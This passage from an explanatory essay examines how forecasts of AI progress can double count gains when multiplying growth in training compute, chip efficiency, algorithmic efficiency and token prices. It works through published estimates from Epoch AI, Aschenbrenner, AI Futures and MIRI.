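The evidence on the size of the data gain is mixed. One large study claimed its dataset made training ten times as efficient, but Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no data experiments themselves, note that most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of each other. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pre-training text to be a one-time gain, while data for later training stages may keep improving.

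Another component is the length of text that models can read at once. According to a rough calculation in Ho and colleagues' appendix, the yearly reduction in loss from increasing this length was 10–60% of the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Some of the apparent improvement in the use of computation may therefore come from giving the model more context for each prediction.

Measured algorithmic gains can also include the effect of physical computation. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. The small model looks more efficient than it is if the computation used to train the teacher isn't counted. Suppose a small model matches an older model using 10 units of computation instead of 100, but its teacher used 1,000. For a company that already has the teacher, it is reasonable to credit algorithms with a tenfold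 gain. But a forecaster who multiplies that gain by the growth in all training computation counts the teacher's 1,000 units twice, once as computation and once as part of the algorithmic gain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models from its newer estimate for this reason. It replaces loss with a single capability score, based on 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, such as mathematics and programming problems. Because the tests range from easy to very hard, the score makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. It also reflects improvements from later training stages, which loss on a standard text mostly misses.

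Their method is simple enough to follow with a calculator. They assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b measures the quality of the algorithm (it is not the exponent in the earlier derivation). They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models within a family share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

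That is twice the earlier 3×, but the result depends heavily on k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in computation needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

The full uncertainty range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. As with Whitfill's β, the less improvement the equation attributes to scale, the more it attributes to algorithms. The authors distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no clear reason to exclude it. If it is correct, the newest of these recipes benefits least from extra computation, so its advantage would shrink as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for LSTMs and Transformers. Each family has only four models, so the evidence is weak either way.

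*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and describes this as its method's most important weakness. The computation required might, for instance, fall faster for models trained with 10²⁵ operations than for those trained with 10²¹, but there was not enough data to check. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. A company could do this by training models with its old and new recipes at small, medium and large sizes. The gap between the two curves of performance against compute would show directly whether one gain can be multiplied by any amount of compute.

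## Where can AI forecasts count the same gain twice?

Three well-known forecasts of AI progress contain little outright double counting, and their authors mostly guard against it. Mistakes are more likely when someone multiplies growth rates from different sources. Total computation, token prices and benchmark scores each combine several gains, so two rates with different names can easily include the same gain.

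### Total compute already includes better chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The last two rates multiply to 5.2×, so higher spending and cheaper computation together account for roughly all of the 5× growth, although the periods differ. A forecaster who multiplied the 5× by 1.49× to allow for better hardware would count the hardware gain twice and get about 7.5× a year. After four years, that forecast would be almost five times too high.

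Longer training runs also contribute to the growth in training computation. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this lengthening. It expects runs longer than about nine months to make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the total would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which Epoch AI estimates already account for 40% to 48% of the growth.

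### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 avoids this problem by starting from dollars. It treats transformative AI as achievable in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

where I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is operations per dollar, A is algorithmic progress and T is the number of operations needed with the algorithms of 2023. Dollars cancel, which leaves operations on both sides.

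The spending factor starts at $61 million, a guess at the cost of training GPT-4, and doesn't include technical progress. The algorithmic factor starts at about 2.5× a year, the rate for image recognition. Epoch AI adjusts that rate for other kinds of AI and caps the total gain. The rate is measured in operations, so faster chips don't affect it.

Any overlap is more likely to be inside F. Epoch AI projects the speed of the best graphics chips, then multiplies it by a further gain from "hardware specialization", which covers parallelism, better use of memory, lower-precision numbers and similar changes. Its median assumption is that this gain grows by about 26% a year, up to a maximum of 250×. If the projected speeds already included the whole gain, the forecast would be about ten times too high after ten years.

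Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that better transistors often explain much of the improvement in AI chips, but still expects more matrix units and lower precision to add a factor of 10 to 100. Lower precision is a separate gain if the projected speeds assume numbers of a fixed length. Matrix units are harder to separate from transistor gains because they need extra transistors. Epoch AI also supports its limit with the 15- to 30-fold lead that Google's first TPU had over the graphics chips of its day. But it sets the starting value of F to match what AI developers were getting in 2023, which already includes the gain from the matrix units they were using.

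The published formula for this factor probably contains a misprint. It uses the larger of the growing gain and 250, but capping the gain at 250 requires using the smaller. As printed, the formula would multiply chip speed by 250 from the first year.

The assumption about spending matters much more than this overlap. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. That change raises spending in 2030 about 65-fold at the midpoints, before any limit applies, while seven years of specialization at the median rate adds a factor of five. With the higher range, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, although Epoch AI says this isn't its overall view.

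### Situational Awareness

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. Multiplied together, these rates give 10× a year, or 10,000× in four years. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, about 100,000×. It combines a hundredfold gain from algorithms with a thousandfold increase in compute, which is at the optimistic end of his range.

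His compute factor is the total compute used in training, so it already includes both higher spending and better chips. He adds no separate factor for hardware, and the two factors don't overlap.

He puts other improvements in a third category, "unhobbling", which covers ways of getting more out of a trained model, such as training on human feedback, letting the model reason step by step, and giving it tools or longer texts to work from. He cites estimates that such techniques can be worth 5 to 30 times more compute, but leaves them out of his total because they are hard to measure on the same scale. Leaving them out also avoids counting gains twice. For example, he lists longer texts under unhobbling, but part of his evidence for algorithmic efficiency comes from a period when models were learning to read longer texts, so multiplying his total by a factor for unhobbling could count some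 of that gain again.

The evidence he uses to illustrate algorithmic progress also overlaps with unhobbling. He says that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell 1,000-fold in under two years. He also reports that better post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction, raised GPT-4's score on MATH from about 50% to 72%. Some of the fall in cost may therefore count as unhobbling.

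Aschenbrenner also infers algorithmic gains from what companies charge developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he rates slightly below the original GPT-4, cost 57 to 85 times less per token. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. He warns that savings in running a model may not match savings in training one, and his growth rate comes mainly from studies that measured computation rather than prices.

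### What does a token price include?

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which gives the price of completing the test. Newer models often write much longer answers, so the price per token can fall faster than the price of an answer.

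They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where performance is the test score on a transformed scale and β₂ shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to hardware costs. They then multiplied the result by 0.7 to remove a 30% annual fall in hardware costs. The table shows the steps for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for a mathematics test based on the AIME competition.

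| Annual fall in price at a fixed score | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, without cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

For mathematics, the full fall in price therefore splits into

2.49 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.28 (algorithms) = 11.7

A forecaster who treated the 11.7× as algorithmic progress would overstate the gain from algorithms about 160-fold after four years. If they also multiplied it by a hardware trend, they would count the gain from cheaper chips twice.

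The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". A 30% improvement cuts the cost of a calculation by only 23%, so the divisor would be 1.3 instead of 1.43. The two estimates of algorithmic progress would then be 3.5× and 3.6×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the hardware rate as about 1.3× but still uses the 3.2× obtained by dividing by 1.43. With Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49×, both estimates would be about 3.1×.

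The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the estimate for science questions fell from 3.2× to 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms had become slightly less efficient, although the uncertainty range includes 1×, or no change. Before any correction for hardware or margins, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest science scores but only 1.7 for those with the lowest.

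The remaining 3× includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of it to distillation from ever better large models. It also warns that this 3× measures the efficiency of running models, so its similarity to the 3× for training doesn't confirm either figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead treats the similarity as agreement and averages the estimates, giving half the weight to falling prices. Averaging avoids the double counting that multiplying the estimates would cause, because a smaller model that matches an older one can be cheaper both to train and to run.

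Benchmark scores can also reflect higher spending. On the science questions, holding price fixed cut the yearly improvement from 1.30 to 0.68 on the transformed scale, so about half of the progress came with more expensive answers. A forecaster who treated the whole trend as algorithmic progress, then multiplied it by growth in spending on answers, would count that half twice. Holding price fixed made less difference in mathematics, where the yearly improvement fell from 2.6 to 2.2.

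### The AI Futures estimates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses effective compute as its main measure of AI capability. In May 2025, one of the group's forecasters estimated that compute was growing 4.5× a year and software efficiency 6.3×, or about 28× a year combined.

In this estimate, "software" covers both pre-training and post-training. The forecaster considered several measurements, mostly between 2.5× and 10× a year, and settled on about 4×. He excluded distillation where he could and wanted to include post-training gains only where the other measurements had missed them. Both choices reduce the risk of double counting.

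He then raised the 4× to 6.3×, a third more doublings, to allow for algorithms that help more at larger scales. He believed none of the measurements included this effect. But the 3× estimate from Ho and colleagues, one of his main sources, covers 2012 to 2023, when training runs grew enormously and Transformers replaced LSTMs. It probably already includes some of the effect, so the adjustment may count part of it twice. He called the size of the adjustment highly uncertain.

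Forecasters who use these rates can also count post-training gains twice. The 3× covers pre-training only, so a forecaster can reasonably multiply it by a separate factor for post-training. The 6× from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already includes both. Suppose the 6× consists of 3× from pre-training and 2× from post-training. Multiplying it by another 2× for post-training gives 12× a year, and after four years the forecast is 16 times too high.

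Overestimating the rate of software progress causes less error in the AI Futures model than in the Direct Approach. The Direct Approach compares effective compute with a requirement set in advance, so any overestimate brings the forecast date forward. The AI Futures model estimates its requirement from the past relationship between effective compute and time horizon. If its estimate of past software growth is too high, each doubling of time horizon appears to need more effective compute, and the two errors cancel as long as both factors in effective compute keep growing at their old rates.

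They stop cancelling if compute growth slows. The same forecaster expects it to fall from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. If that happens and software efficiency keeps growing 6.3× a year, overall progress continues at 68% of its old pace. If the true rate for software is a steady 3×, overall progress continues at 59% of its old pace.

### Do gains on different tasks compound?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, raises another objection to multiplying yearly rates. Cheaper computation keeps its value because it helps with almost any task, but he argues that most algorithmic gains apply only to the methods and tests of their time. He compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, without its total harvest growing a thousandfold.

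Suppose three tasks each take one unit of compute. Each year, a new method cuts the compute needed for a different task to a third. After three years, the total has fallen from three units to one, a gain of 3×, although multiplying the yearly gains gives 27×. Each gain is real and is counted only once, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that all three apply to every task.

Nesov cites a controlled comparison in which six years of improvements cut the compute a Transformer needed to about a fifth, a gain of only 1.3× a year. Critics replied that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still help at much larger scales, and that other comparisons suggest gains can compound for at least three years. Nesov answered that an old improvement counts towards future progress only if new models still use it and it helps on tests that still matter.

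Experiments that retrained small models give some support to the concern about double counting, since four changes to the Transformer together saved much less compute than their separate gains implied. But the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers has lasted for years. A forecaster can check a long-run rate of progress by comparing the first and last models on the same test, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet, instead of multiplying yearly gains from different tests.

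### Catching up and moving the frontier

One recent estimate of algorithmic progress is far higher than 3×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how much less compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models.

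The method starts with a score on an index that averages ten tests. It finds each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through those models. Repeated for different scores, this shows the training compute needed falling by a median of 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives 57×.

Catching up to a capability can be faster than reaching it first, because later developers can train on earlier models' outputs and know the goal is achievable. The 300× a year that comes from multiplying 60× catch-up progress by 5× growth in training compute therefore doesn't describe progress at the frontier. The multiplication also counts compute twice when a small model is efficient because it was trained on a large model's outputs. Multiplying catch-up progress by the gain in computing per dollar is reasonable,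 because the catch-up estimate is measured in operations rather than dollars. If catch-up progress is 20× a year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, copying an existing capability becomes about 30 times cheaper each year.

The estimates vary widely between scores, from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest starts with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. The author accepts that algorithms hadn't improved tenfold in a week. After a critic questioned the influence of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the author removed both and still found a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also notes that newer models do more computation when answering, which the estimate leaves out. Overall,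 the author estimates 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. This supports a catch-up rate above 3× a year but doesn't establish how far above.

An Epoch AI essay similarly distinguishes advances that mainly let more people train a model of a given quality from those that also improve the largest models. The second kind gives companies a reason to spend more on compute. Spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms improved rapidly, though this doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase. If they did, the two trends would be dependent, but this wouldn't be double counting.

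### What if compute growth slows?

Algorithmic progress can also depend on compute. Suppose training compute has grown 4.1× a year and measured algorithmic progress has been 3× a year, so effective compute has grown 12.3× a year. If growth in compute then falls to 1.5× a year and algorithmic progress stays at 3×, effective compute grows by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5× a year, or 4.5⁴ ≈ 410× over four years.

Now suppose that part of the algorithmic gain grows in proportion to C^0.35, where C is training compute, and the rest continues at a steady rate. The exponent comes from the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs.

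1. While compute grew 4.1× a year, the scale-dependent part grew by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64×.
2. The steady part must have supplied the rest of the 3×, so it grew by 3 ÷ 1.64, or about 1.83×.
3. Once compute grows only 1.5× a year, the scale-dependent part grows by 1.5^0.35, or about 1.15×.
4. Algorithmic progress falls to 1.83 × 1.15, or about 2.11× a year.
5. Effective compute grows by 1.5 × 2.11, or about 3.17× a year.
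6. Over four years, that is 3.17⁴, or about 100×.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives an even lower figure. If growth in compute for experiments slows in step with growth in training compute, the whole algorithmic gain also slows, to about 1.4× a year.

| How algorithms respond to slower compute growth | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
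| They don't | 3× | 4.5× | 410× |
| Part of the gain slows | 2.1× | 3.2× | 100× |
| The whole gain slows | 1.4× | 2.1× | 18× |

All three rows are consistent with past growth of 12.3× a year. In the second row, effective compute reaches 410× about 15 months later than in the first. In the third, it takes more than eight years instead of four.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that scale-dependent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute. Under the second row's assumptions, if compute stopped growing, only the steady 1.83× a year would remain. Algorithms would then contribute 11× in four years, compared with 81× if the 3× a year continued.

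Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some support for the steady part. It classes layer normalization, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, as independent of compute, because the technique sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. But the 100× is only an illustration, because it combines an exponent from experiments on small models with a growth rate from a separate historical study. The steady part could also change as researchers adjust to slower growth in compute.
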